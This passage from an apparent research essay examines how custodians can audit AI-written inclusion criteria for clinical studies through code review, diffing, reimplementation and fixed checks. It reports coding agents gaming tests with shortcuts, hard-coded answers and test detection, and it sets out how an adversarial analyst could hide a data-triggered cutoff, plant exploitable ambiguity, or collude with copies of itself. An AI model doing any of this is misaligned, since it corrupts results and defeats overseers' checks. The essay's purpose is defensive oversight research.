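Programming offers a closer parallel to the dry run, because a coding agent often knows that its work will be tested. AgentPressureBench is a benchmark that pressures coding agents to raise a score. In 403 of its 1,326 runs, or about 30%, the agent raised the score with a shortcut instead of doing the task better. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5's programs apparently contained answers keyed to the data that would test them, while Claude Opus 4.8's contained none.

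An agent that treats a dry run as a score to maximize could treat inclusion criteria the same way, even if it aimed only to get its code to pass and had no preference between treatments A and B. The resulting error might favor either treatment, so this agent would be careless about the truth but not fully adversarial.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies tested an agent that writes inclusion criteria without seeing the data and then hands them to someone else to freeze and run. The agents that selected results had already seen them. An agent that hasn't seen the data would have to predict which records a rule will remove and which answer that will favor, so even one willing to cheat might guess wrong.

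A researcher could give every agent the same data dictionary and the same earlier paper on hospital costs, which mentions that A has more very expensive patients. Half the agents would work for the maker of A and half for the maker of B. Each would write a cost rule, a generator and a list of scenarios. After the freeze, the researcher would compare the share of rules in each half that remove A's $300,000 patients. If the client has no influence, the two shares should be about the same.

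If half of the agents working for B and 70% of those working for A wrote such a rule, an experiment with about 93 agents in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, all 186 runs would cost about $312. The researcher should also include a version that asks for a compelling result, since GPT-6-Luna responded to that request but not to opinions.

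The answer wouldn't stay valid for long. Gunsilius and colleagues cite work by Owen Queen and James Zou, who found that most published findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months. A custodian relying on a reassuring result would have to repeat the experiment with each new model.

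## Code audits: what review and diffing have found

The diesel engine software mentioned earlier is the best-documented case of software detecting that it was being tested. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the engine software of Volkswagen and Fiat cars. Volkswagen's software had a branch that used input data to detect a test, and finding that branch took more than testing.

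### How the engine software recognized a test

In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a prescribed speed from second to second. The speeds are public so that independent laboratories can repeat the test, but carmakers also know exactly what to expect.

Volkswagen's software used a variable called the "acoustic condition", a name that doesn't mention emissions. While the variable was 1, the engine ran clean. The software set it to 1 at almost every start, since this required only ordinary temperatures and air pressure. It then compared the distance the car had traveled with pairs of curves. Each pair showed the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered by each moment of a known test. Once the car had gone outside every pair, it could not be in any of those tests, so the software set the variable to 0. The engine then switched to other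 settings for fuel injection and exhaust recirculation, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

The detector became more elaborate over time. Versions from 2006 had no curves, some from May 2007 had five pairs of them, and later ones had seven and then ten. Four versions from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions, also monitored the steering wheel. For three of the ten pairs, the detector ruled out a test if the wheel was held more than 20 degrees off center for a second, presumably because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

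The engine ran clean until some measurement showed that the car was not being tested, so a mistake left it running clean on an ordinary road rather than dirty in the laboratory. The hospital code with the hidden $60,000 cutoff works the same way. It follows the specification until it reaches a record with no discharge date.

A detector can also be much simpler. Fiat's 500X relied mainly on a timer. About 27 minutes after the engine started, roughly when a standard test ends, the software began regenerating its nitrogen oxide trap less often. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that switched to a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because laboratories tested cars with it off.

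### What the auditors needed

Laboratory tests missed Volkswagen's device because they measured only the exhaust, and only on drives where the software kept it clean. Repeating the tests would have given the same result. In the formal definition of clean software, these drives are the standard inputs.

Contag and his co-authors read the program instead. They got copies of the engine software from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. The enthusiasts' websites also had documents from Bosch, the engine computer's maker, that explained what each variable did. Felix Domke, a member of the team, had already helped describe the device in one Volkswagen model, so they knew roughly what to look for.

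To search hundreds of versions, they wrote a program called CURVEDIFF, which examines the software without running it:

1. It translates the software into a form in which each variable receives a value only once, so that it can trace where every number comes from and where it goes.
2. It finds every place where the software reads a value off a curve.
3. It pairs up readings that use the same input but different curves, if the software then checks whether a number lies between the two results.
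4. It compares each pair of curves with the published test cycles. A cycle matches if its first 90% lies between the curves.

The team ran CURVEDIFF on 963 versions and got results for 924, usually in less than two minutes each. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44%, spread over eight years of releases. In 333 of the 406, at least one pair of curves was active. In the other 73, the curves held values that no drive could satisfy, which turned the check off.

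CURVEDIFF finds only devices that compare a drive with curves. Contag and colleagues found Fiat's timer by reading the documents and the software themselves. They also point out that a carmaker could recognize a test from the engine's torque or the air temperature, and that CURVEDIFF would miss this.

Frozen inclusion criteria are easier to audit because the source code is available, its intended behavior is specified, and the whole program may fit on a page. But the auditor also needs everything the program reads. Contag and his co-authors found no evidence that the carmakers wrote any of the code. Bosch wrote it, and the carmakers filled in the constants and curves. Without the curves, a reviewer would have seen only a routine that checks whether a distance lies between two limits.

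### What to freeze besides the script

Inclusion criteria can also depend on other files, so the freeze has to cover at least four things besides the script:

| Item | How a later change could alter who is included |
|---|---|
| Libraries | A new version may handle missing costs differently. |
| Configuration | The cutoff may be in a settings file. |
| Lookup tables | A list of diagnosis codes may define "confirmed diagnosis", so deleting a code removes its patients. |
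| Random seeds | If the rule keeps one random admission per patient, a new seed changes which admission counts. |

Software libraries can affect results even when nobody is cheating. Wei and colleagues, who built the CONFIRM system for AI analysts of brain scans, describe a dataset processed with four versions of the same image-processing software. The version used was associated with participants' ages, so a difference between versions could have looked like an effect of aging.

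Random seeds also allow selection. Someone who can rerun the criteria on the real data with 20 seeds can keep the most favorable result, even if the script never changes.

### What a diff can show

A diff shows where two files differ, whereas comparing their hashes shows only whether they do. A standard text diff looks for the longest series of lines that both files contain in the same order, then lists all other lines as deleted or added. If someone changes the cutoff from 200000 to 60000 after the freeze, the diff lists one deleted line and one added line.

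Comparing the frozen code with the code that ran should normally show no differences. If a crash forces a repair, only a few lines will differ, but reading those lines alone isn't enough. Suppose the code crashes on missing costs, and a harmless-looking one-line repair replaces them with zero. Patients with no recorded cost now pass the rule "keep costs up to $200,000" and pull down the average cost for their treatment. The custodian should therefore repeat the dry runs with the repaired code, including some tables with missing costs.

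One way to diff outputs is to compare, as suggested earlier, how many patients the criteria remove in the dry runs and in the real data. Suppose the generator is realistic and the dry runs remove 0.25% of patients, but a hidden $60,000 cutoff takes effect on the real table and removes 1.25%. An auditor could tell from the difference that something is wrong, but not what, because an honest cutoff would also remove more patients than the dry runs did if the real costs had a longer tail than the simulated ones.

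An auditor can distinguish between these explanations by checking the patient with the lowest costs among those excluded for cost. If the cutoff is $200,000, that patient's costs must be above $200,000, however long the tail of the cost distribution is. If they were $80,000, the code does not match its specification.

Emissions tests allow a similar comparison. Road tests had shown that Fiat Chrysler's diesel cars emitted far more than they did in official tests, but the company denied that its cars could detect a laboratory test. The emissions figures alone couldn't establish whether the denial was true. In the software, one set of rules applied early in a drive and another applied later.

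A flaw already in the code when it was frozen can pass both comparisons. Suppose the specification has $200,000 but the frozen code has $20,000. The frozen code and the code that ran are identical, and with a realistic generator the criteria remove the same share of patients from simulated and real data. To find the error, someone has to compare the code with the specification, or with a program someone else wrote from it.

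A diff is much more powerful when there is a trusted version to compare against. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) describes a study in which the computer scientists Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner planted a bug in Yee's voting software, Pvote. They chose one that would survive the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. The reviewers knew the bug was in a marked region of 100 lines. When Wagner later posted the puzzle online, he left out the part of the documentation that contained the original code, because a diff would have exposed the bug at once.

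When an AI analyst writes new criteria, there is no trusted original to compare them with. The analyst's earlier drafts are a poor substitute because a diff between them shows only what changed. It would show a check for missing dates added just before the freeze, but not one that an adversarial analyst had included from the beginning.

### Looking for special cases

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI auditor for code that has already passed its tests. The auditor examines a coding agent's changes, lists the branches the tests never ran, and judges whether the task called for those branches. It also looks for code that contains hard-coded correct answers, gives test inputs special treatment, or checks whether it is running in a test environment.

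TestJack rejects the code only if the auditor can write a new test that a known correct solution passes and the agent's code fails. A second AI agent then checks that the task really requires the behavior being tested.

On five programming benchmarks, TestJack rejected 1,545 of the 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests, or 34.4%. These include ordinary oversights as well as cheating. In one of the blatant cases, the task was to make a compressed file smaller than an earlier one, and the official test compared only their lengths. The agent's code cut off the end of the file, which left it unreadable.

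Reading the submitted code helped auditors catch far more faulty solutions. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues had an AI write extra tests from the task and its correct solution, without seeing any agent's code. Those tests caught 13.4% of the solutions that full audits had rejected. The share rose to 72.4% when the auditor also examined a few randomly chosen solutions for each task and reused the resulting tests on the others. This cheaper method also rejected many solutions that the full audits had accepted, often because the task's wording was unclear.

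There is no known correct program for hospital criteria, but the specification gives the correct verdict on most individual patients. An auditor who suspects the discharge-date branch can make a table with one missing date and one patient who cost $100,000. If the code drops that patient, the branch is real. Anyone can repeat the test, so an AI auditor that works this way needs to be trusted only when it reports that it found nothing.

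### How often reviewers find flaws

Expert human reviewers can miss a planted flaw almost every time. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. Conference reviewers judge a whole paper, though, so someone hired to check 30 lines of code for a hidden branch should do better.

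Many human reviewers don't open the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several noted that an AI reviewer had found problems in the analysis scripts, and one said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code. But some of the scientists hadn't fully checked the code themselves, so their comments are better evidence that AI reviewers read code than that they interpret it correctly.

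AI reviewers also miss most errors planted in papers. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers, each with one deliberate error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, while those that used a much larger model did so in 15% to 21%. In some failures, the system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review, so a custodian who uses an AI reviewer should read the log too.

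They do better on code, but the results vary widely:

| Benchmark | Bugs | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench | 584 real defects from software projects | About 33% |
| CRBugBench | Bugs that people found before accepting the code | 79.6% |
| CRBugBench | Bugs that people found after accepting the code | 64.2% |

The CR-Bench figure comes from *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), in which the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1% of the defects. The CRBugBench figures come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), whose best reviewer used Claude Opus 5 and got credit for a bug if one of its top five comments identified it. The two benchmarks use different bugs and scoring rules, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress.

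The 64.2% is probably the more relevant of the two CRBugBench figures, because the people who accepted the code had missed those bugs, as they would have to miss a hidden branch. Two reviewers with that detection rate would both miss a bug about 13% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The figure would be higher for two copies of the same model, because they tend to overlook the same things.

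None of these bugs was hidden on purpose, so the rates overstate how often reviewers would catch an adversarial analyst's loopholes. But the benchmarks draw on large software projects, and inclusion criteria are usually short, which may make them easier to review. Nobody can estimate from these figures how often a reviewer would find a $60,000 cutoff hidden behind a missing date.

A custodian could measure a reviewer's detection rate directly by planting branches in copies of honest criteria. *First Come First Served* (2022) offers a useful design. It put two defects into a change that covered five files, randomly varied which defect came first and which came last, and didn't tell the reviewers there were any. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted 357 errors in 30 papers, also gave its twelve AI systems clean copies to measure false alarms. If a reviewer found all 30 planted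 branches, its detection rate for branches of that kind would be above 90%, with 95% confidence.

### Reading the paper, or the code and logs

What a reviewer can see matters as much as who the reviewer is. For the test of an AI auditor mentioned earlier, Luo and colleagues prepared 200 AI-generated projects for each of four kinds of flaw, and half of each set had the flaw. Seeing the code and logs as well as the paper helped with all four:

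| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper, code and logs | False alarms, paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Reporting only flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best runs | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

With code and logs, the auditor caught 78% of flawed projects, up from 47% without them, and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones, down from 44%. That 30% is still too high for routine use. If 10 of every 100 analyses were flawed, the auditor would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. The auditor used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model, and current models may do better.

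The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match. An adversarial analyst would have no reason to record its misconduct in the logs, and Luo and his co-authors say their method may fail on misconduct that never appears there.

Methodological flaws can sometimes be found from the paper alone. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes a published gesture-recognition study that had let test data into training, and several language models found the problem by reading the publication. This was a single case, and the study's results contained visible signs of the flaw.

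Undisclosed exclusions are harder to detect from the paper alone. In another of Luo's experiments, the AI system Agent Laboratory had to classify data with deliberately wrong labels, so its accuracy should have been at most about 70%. One run reported 71%. The researchers read its code and found that it had used only some of the records, which its paper didn't mention. In one other run, the system made up a dataset, and the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. The system may likewise have left out records in the first run as a shortcut and not to cheat.

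*Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports that Claude Code, which can run programs, found more mathematical and numerical errors in astrophysics papers than a single request to Claude did. A reviewer of inclusion criteria should likewise be able to run the code on its own tables, not just read it.

### Fixed checks in place of a reviewer

CONFIRM, the system for brain scans, doesn't ask a reviewer whether a result is sound. Once the plan is hashed and the analysis has run, ordinary code applies five checks:

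1. The result must remain significant after a correction for every test the AI ran.
2. The analysis must adjust for any recorded site, scanner or software difference between the groups.
3. The sample must be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect.
4. At least 60% of a fixed set of alternative analyses must agree with the result.
5. The result must appear again, in the same direction, in separate data.

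To test CONFIRM, Wei and his co-authors built 150 deliberately flawed claims. In 42 of them, for example, the two groups came mostly from different scanning sites, so a difference between scanners could look like a difference between patients. They also used 46 claims from the scientific literature. Published evidence supported 31 of these and contradicted 15.

| Method | Accepted, planted flaws | Accepted, contradicted by literature | Accepted, supported by literature |
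|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules from an earlier system | 38% | 40% | 65% |
| Single AI judge | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Significant in every dataset | 28% | 13% | 52% |
| Panel of three AI judges | 23% | 13% | 48% |
| CONFIRM, checks 1 and 2 | 3% | 40% | 61% |
| CONFIRM, checks 1, 2 and 5 | 1% | 13% | 48% |
| CONFIRM, all five checks | 0% | 13% | 48% |

The four other methods accepted 79% to 100% of the claims with different scanning sites. The AI judges did so even though the evidence they were given included the link between site and group.

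The planted flaws and the checks come from the same list. Each kind of flaw breaks a requirement that CONFIRM enforces, so a good score is close to guaranteed. When Wei and his co-authors removed the check for site and scanner differences, CONFIRM accepted 24% of the planted flaws instead of none, about as many as the panel of AI judges. Removing any other check added at most two percentage points. Nearly all of CONFIRM's advantage on the planted flaws therefore comes from one check that matches one kind of flaw.

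The claims from the literature are a fairer test, because nobody designed them to fail a particular check. On these claims, the full version of CONFIRM did no better than the panel of AI judges or a simple requirement of significance in every dataset. Each method accepted 2 of the 15 contradicted claims. With so few claims, the true acceptance rate could be from 2% to 40%, so this result doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

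The objection limits what the 0% means, but the checks are still useful. Differences between scanning sites are a well-known problem, and the AI judges ignored them even though they had the evidence. A fixed rule applies every time. Even when GPT-5.5 learned which checks the flawed claims had failed and proposed revisions, none of the 10,716 revised analyses that CONFIRM ran passed. CONFIRM did not allow the revisions to change the central question or the thresholds.

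The comparison with alternative analyses is the most relevant check for inclusion criteria, but the planted flaws tested it least. It uses 24 versions of each single-measure analysis, which pair three ways to treat outliers (keep them, remove them or cap them) with eight combinations of other choices. If a result appears only when the analysis removes outliers, at most 8 of the 24 versions agree, and the claim fails. But if capping outliers gives the same answer as removing them, 16 of the 24 (67%) can agree, which is enough to pass, so the check could miss a cutoff that decides the result.

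None of the 150 planted flaws was designed for this check, and removing the check didn't change any of the results. Anyone who adapts CONFIRM to hospital costs should add claims that depend on a biased cutoff, such as the $200,000 cutoff that removes only A's patients. Someone who hasn't seen the list of checks should write these claims.

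## Reimplementation experiments: what a second version reveals

Independent reimplementation starts from the specification rather than from the analyst's code, as review and diffing do, so nobody has to suspect a problem or know where in the code to look.

### Where the two programs have to run

The hospital code has a hidden $60,000 cutoff that applies when any discharge date is missing. The second programmer reads "drop costs above $200,000" and writes only that rule. Every simulated patient has a discharge date, so the two programs agree on every simulated table, no matter how many the checker tries. On the real table, the checker finds 100 patients whom the second program keeps and the analyst's program drops. All of them are on A and cost $80,000 each.

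A reimplementation can expose code that detects the real data and behaves differently on it, but only if both programs run on the real records. The custodian can run them and compare the two lists of patients before calculating any averages, so that the analyst can't revise the criteria in light of the results.

The procedure also needs a rule for disagreements. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. A custodian could similarly withhold the result until someone has checked the disputed patients against the specification.

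Reimplementation doesn't reveal bias in the specification, such as the $81,300 cutoff, or in the list of scenarios, because the second programmer copies both. It could even make a biased study look better, because the analyst could truthfully report that two independent programs gave identical results.

To catch this kind of bias, someone has to duplicate an earlier step. Knight and Leveson mention a team that wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent before anyone wrote a program. Another team used three specifications in different languages, but one person wrote all three, so only the notation was independent. For the hospital study, a second person could choose a cutoff and a list of scenarios from the research question alone. Honest people often choose different cutoffs, so a difference wouldn't prove bias, but the custodian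 could include both in the final run.

### Nine teams and one group of patients

The comparison is easy in the hospital example because "drop costs above $200,000" has one obvious meaning. Most medical studies have longer criteria. Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible variability*, asked nine teams to rebuild the patient group from a published study of a class of diabetes drugs in people who also had chronic lung disease. The researchers chose that study partly because it described its methods completely.

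The 54 participants knew the database format and the software, and each team had at least one informatician and one epidemiologist or clinician. The organizers gave them ready-made lists of diagnosis and drug codes, so that only the logic of the criteria could vary. The organizers and the original study's lead author had already built a reference version with 10 inclusion criteria. The teams worked separately for a day, and the organizers then ran every version on the same insurance database.

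The nine teams matched the reference on an average of 4 of the 10 criteria. The reference version selected 6,196 patients, while the teams' versions selected between 2,159 and 63,619, or from about a third as many to ten times as many. All nine teams got the minimum age and the required year of earlier records right. The slide deck *OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge* (Ostropolets, 2022) reports that all nine deviated on two other criteria, and that every team was confident it could translate the paper's logic.

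The researchers measured overlap as the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either. Overlap with the reference ranged from 0% to 35.4%, and the nine values on the slides have a median of 15.3%. The paper gives the median as 9.4%, but this is probably an error because it falls below the interquartile range the paper reports, 15.3% to 16.2%. The teams' groups overlapped no more with one another than with the reference, with a median of 10%, so a majority vote among the teams would not have settled which patients belonged.

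Much of the disagreement came from sentences that look clear. One criterion required one inpatient or two outpatient encounters with diabetes and lung disease in the year before the patient started the drug, based on diagnoses or prescriptions. The teams coded this in four ways, none of which matched the reference. They differed on whether both diseases had to appear at the same visit, whether a prescription counted without a visit, and whether the year included the day the patient started the drug.

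This was one study and one day's work, and the teams might have done better with more time. Ostropolets and her co-authors recommend that researchers always share their code and treat the code rather than the text as the authority on what a study did. This is good advice for honest researchers, but it doesn't protect against an adversarial analyst, because anyone who reruns the shared code also reruns its hidden branch.

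### Cheating that looks like a different reading

When honest programmers disagree this much, a dishonest one can go unnoticed. The hidden $60,000 cutoff changes the decision on 100 of 10,000 patients, so the analyst's list and the honest list still overlap by 99%. If honest teams typically overlap by 15%, a 99% overlap would not look suspicious.

An analyst that drafts the specification can also create the ambiguity it needs. Suppose the specification is "drop stays that cost more than $200,000", and 40 of A's 100 patients who cost $80,000 are still on the ward. The second programmer uses the costs recorded so far and keeps all 40. The analyst's code estimates the final cost of each unfinished stay, gets more than $200,000 for each of these patients, and drops them. As calculated earlier, dropping them roughly doubles A's advantage. The checker would see the disagreement, but the analyst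 could defend its reading, and nobody could show that it had planned the ambiguity.

Simple criteria make deviations much harder to excuse. No team misread the minimum age, and an analyst would have no excuse for estimating costs if the specification required the "recorded cost on the day of export".

### Tightening the specification

A randomized experiment shows how much a reimplementation depends on what the second programmer receives. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to reproduce the results of a study of immigration and support for social policy. Thirty-nine teams received the paper and its code, and the other 46 received only a description of the methods and findings.

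| | Paper and code | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| Results with the same sign and significance as the original | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Results within 1% of the original | 76.9% | 48.1% |
| Teams with at least 95% of results within 1% | 61.5% | 6.5% |

Only 3 of the 46 teams without the code reproduced nearly everything (last row), although the first row looks reassuring. A checker who compared only the conclusions would miss most of the differences, which is another reason to compare lists of patients.

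Some of the differences were about whom to include. For example, some teams coded people in the labor force as 1 and everyone else, including people with missing answers, as 0. This added people whom the original study had dropped. Even the teams with the code made mistakes, such as copying a line and forgetting to change the variable's name.

AI agents face the same gaps. When Alizadeh and colleagues had agents reproduce results from the same immigration study, four choices about the sample and the coding of variables were missing from both the paper and its supplement. One was how to treat 999,996, a code for "no answer" in the income column. The agents' samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents. The original code would have settled all four choices. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler and colleagues (2026) likewise trace many of their agents' discrepancies to details the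 papers omitted.

More detailed instructions help, but they may not be enough for complicated criteria. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to calculate clinical measures, such as severity scores, from intensive care records. On eight of the 28 tasks, adding a complete written statement of the clinical rules raised the share of values matching a reference program by 16 percentage points. Across all 28, though, only 25 of 280 runs with written guidance passed every check, compared with 13 of 280 without it. The guidance hardly changed which rows the agents returned.

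The reference in that benchmark isn't always right either, so a mismatch shows only that two programs differ. Clinicians who reviewed the reference noted, for example, that one severity score counts a missing organ measurement as zero.

For a short rule such as the hospital cutoff, a custodian can remove most of the ambiguity before the freeze:

1. Attach example patients with their correct verdicts, including one who costs exactly $200,000, one with no recorded cost and one who is still on the ward. Knight and Leveson gave each of their programmers 15 worked examples.
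2. Run both programs on simulated tables full of such odd records.
3. When the programs disagree, correct the program that is wrong. If the specification is unclear, amend it in writing and send both programmers the same amendment.
4. Freeze both programs, and only then run them on the real table.

Comparing the programs on simulated data removes innocent disagreements, so a disagreement on the real data is harder to dismiss as innocent, though the simulated comparison can't reveal the hidden branch. The programmers must not see each other's code during this step. If the second programmer adopts the analyst's reading each time, the programs will agree, but the second will no longer be an independent check.

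### Programs that go wrong together

Two programs can also agree because both make the same mistake. Engineers have worried about this since they began running several versions of critical software side by side and accepting the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. If two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both would fail on only 1 input in a million.

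Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted program.

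Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program.

The researchers had removed ambiguities from the specification after an earlier experiment, and they didn't blame it for the shared faults. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at the chosen point is 0 or 180 degrees. The specification was clear, but more than one student got the geometry wrong by forgetting the 180-degree case.

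Shared mistakes are even harder to detect with inclusion criteria. Each missile program produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, so two programs could fail on the same input in different ways, and comparing their results would still reveal a problem. An inclusion rule either includes or excludes a patient, so two programs that are both wrong about a patient always agree.

### The same experiment with coding agents

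In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts in total. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
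| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

More than half of the agents' programs, including every admitted program from OpenAI's Codex, made no mistakes. But the programs that failed often failed together, even across different companies' models and programming languages.

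Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Each program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents used the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The published averages imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs.

Ron and his co-authors also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. Much of this gain came from outvoting the single worst program, without which the others averaged about 173 failures. Voting couldn't fix the circle mistake when two or three programs in a group shared it, so the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

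Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a much wider range of tasks. They gave 224 programming contest problems to twelve models and measured how much a majority vote improved on a single program. For groups of three programs, the improvement was 43% of what independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all.

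The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest and smallest permitted inputs. This is a bad sign for hospital data, where the difficult records are also the unusual ones. Programs that seemed to fail differently also often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but the main cause was that they relied on overall quantities, such as a grid's size, and ignored how its values were arranged.

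Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the largest models, and several of the twelve they did test are now old. Contest problems have precise specifications, so programs written from vaguer specifications might agree less often or share more misreadings.

Extra copies of one model add little in other tasks as well. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model on yes-or-no forecasting questions. If errors have a correlation of ρ, n copies are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4.

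These comparisons depend on what "independent" means. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even when neither influences the other. This affects how to interpret Knight and Leveson's result, since their calculation assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every input. The distinction makes little difference to a custodian, because comparing two versions won't reveal a mistake they share, whatever caused it.

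### When the second programmer shares the analyst's aim

All the programmers in these coding experiments were trying to write correct code. An honest second programmer should expose a deliberate branch much more reliably than an ordinary mistake, because nobody accidentally writes a rule that lowers the cutoff to $60,000 when a discharge date is missing. The shared failures found by Knight and Leveson, or by Nogueira and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence of how often an honest reimplementation would miss deliberate cheating.

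An adversarial analyst could still exploit shared mistakes if it can predict them. It could write a specification that is correct but easy to misread, with the common misreading favoring A, and then deliberately program the misreading. If the second programmer makes the same mistake, the programs would agree, and if the custodian discovered the error anyway, it would look innocent. In the missile experiment, if one program had the circle mistake, another picked at random had a 36% chance of having it too (17 of the other 47).

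The situation is worse if the second programmer is a copy of the analyst and is also trying to make A look cheap. The two copies have the same training, specification and data dictionary, so they may choose the same trigger and cutoff without communicating. Their cutoffs don't even have to match exactly, because any hidden cutoff from $60,000 to just under $80,000 drops the same 100 patients from the hospital data.

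Each copy takes a risk by cheating, because it can't check what the other has done. If only one copy cheats, or if they choose very different cutoffs, the lists differ and the custodian investigates. The lists may still agree if the copies use different triggers, such as missing discharge dates in one and ten-digit patient numbers in the other, because both branches run on the real table. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of choosing the most obvious branch, both choose it 36% of the time.

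None of these experiments measured how often cheating copies would match. A researcher could instruct 50 copies of a model to write criteria that secretly favor A, then count how many of the 1,225 pairs drop the same patients.

Until someone runs that test, a custodian shouldn't use a copy of the analyst as the second programmer. A model from another company is better, though the missile experiment shows that different companies' models can make the same mistake. A person is a good choice for a short rule. The second programmer also shouldn't know who is paying for the study, since a programmer can't deliberately favor a treatment without knowing which one to favor.

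If only copies of one model are available, the custodian could give them opposite aims. In the forecasting experiment, the researchers told some copies to bet against the truth, and their errors correlated at −0.33 with those of the honest copies. This suggests that different instructions can make copies of one model err differently. If one copy worked for the maker of A and another for the maker of B, the two would have reason to resolve any ambiguity in opposite directions, and their lists would show where they had done so.

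### Double programming in clinical trials

Reimplementation is already routine in clinical trials, where it is called independent or double programming. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the UK's registered trial units. Of the 31 that replied, 24 used independent programming, 10 used code review, and 2 had another statistician rerun the existing code. Most of the 24 focused its use on the trial's main outcome.

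Zheng, in *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation*, models how many errors this practice misses. The model divides a program into small steps. If only one programmer makes an error in a step, the outputs differ and the comparison reveals it. If both make an error in the same step, the model treats it as undetectable. When the two programmers average a and b errors per step, the expected numbers per step are:

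Errors that the comparison reveals = (a + b) × e^−(a + b)

Errors that stay hidden = a × b × e^−(a + b)

If two programmers each make an error in about 1% of a program's 100 steps, comparing their versions reveals about two errors and leaves an expected 0.01 or so hidden. Zheng concludes that a comparison with many discrepancies probably also leaves more errors hidden, since carelessness raises both numbers.

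This conclusion relies on the programmers making errors independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson rejected. Suppose the second programmer repeats a third of the first one's errors, and both still have an error rate of 1%. The expected number of hidden errors rises from 0.01 to 0.33, while the number the comparison reveals falls from about 2 to 1.3. The result looks cleaner but is less reliable. If two copies cheat in the same way, the comparison might reveal no discrepancies at all.

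Zheng believes that most hidden errors come from algorithms and data-handling conventions based on the trial's plan, and advises the second programmer to study the plan independently. For inclusion criteria, this means working from the specification without asking the analyst to explain it.

Because trial units have limited staff, Gamble and her co-authors recommend matching the amount of checking to the risk, based on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone would notice it. They see no need to validate a program that only helps a statistician explore the data. But an error in a program that decides which participants enter the analysis could do major harm, so they recommend independent programming when the rules are complex. For simple rules, they accept a code review combined with detailed checks of the output against the raw data. They also warn that a unit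 that routinely double-programs only the main outcome may neglect greater risks elsewhere.

This guidance is about honest errors, which are more likely in complicated code. An adversarial analyst can deliberately bias a simple rule as well as a complex one, so simplicity is a weaker reason to skip the second program when the analyst may be adversarial. A second program for a rule such as "drop costs above $200,000" also takes only a few lines of code.
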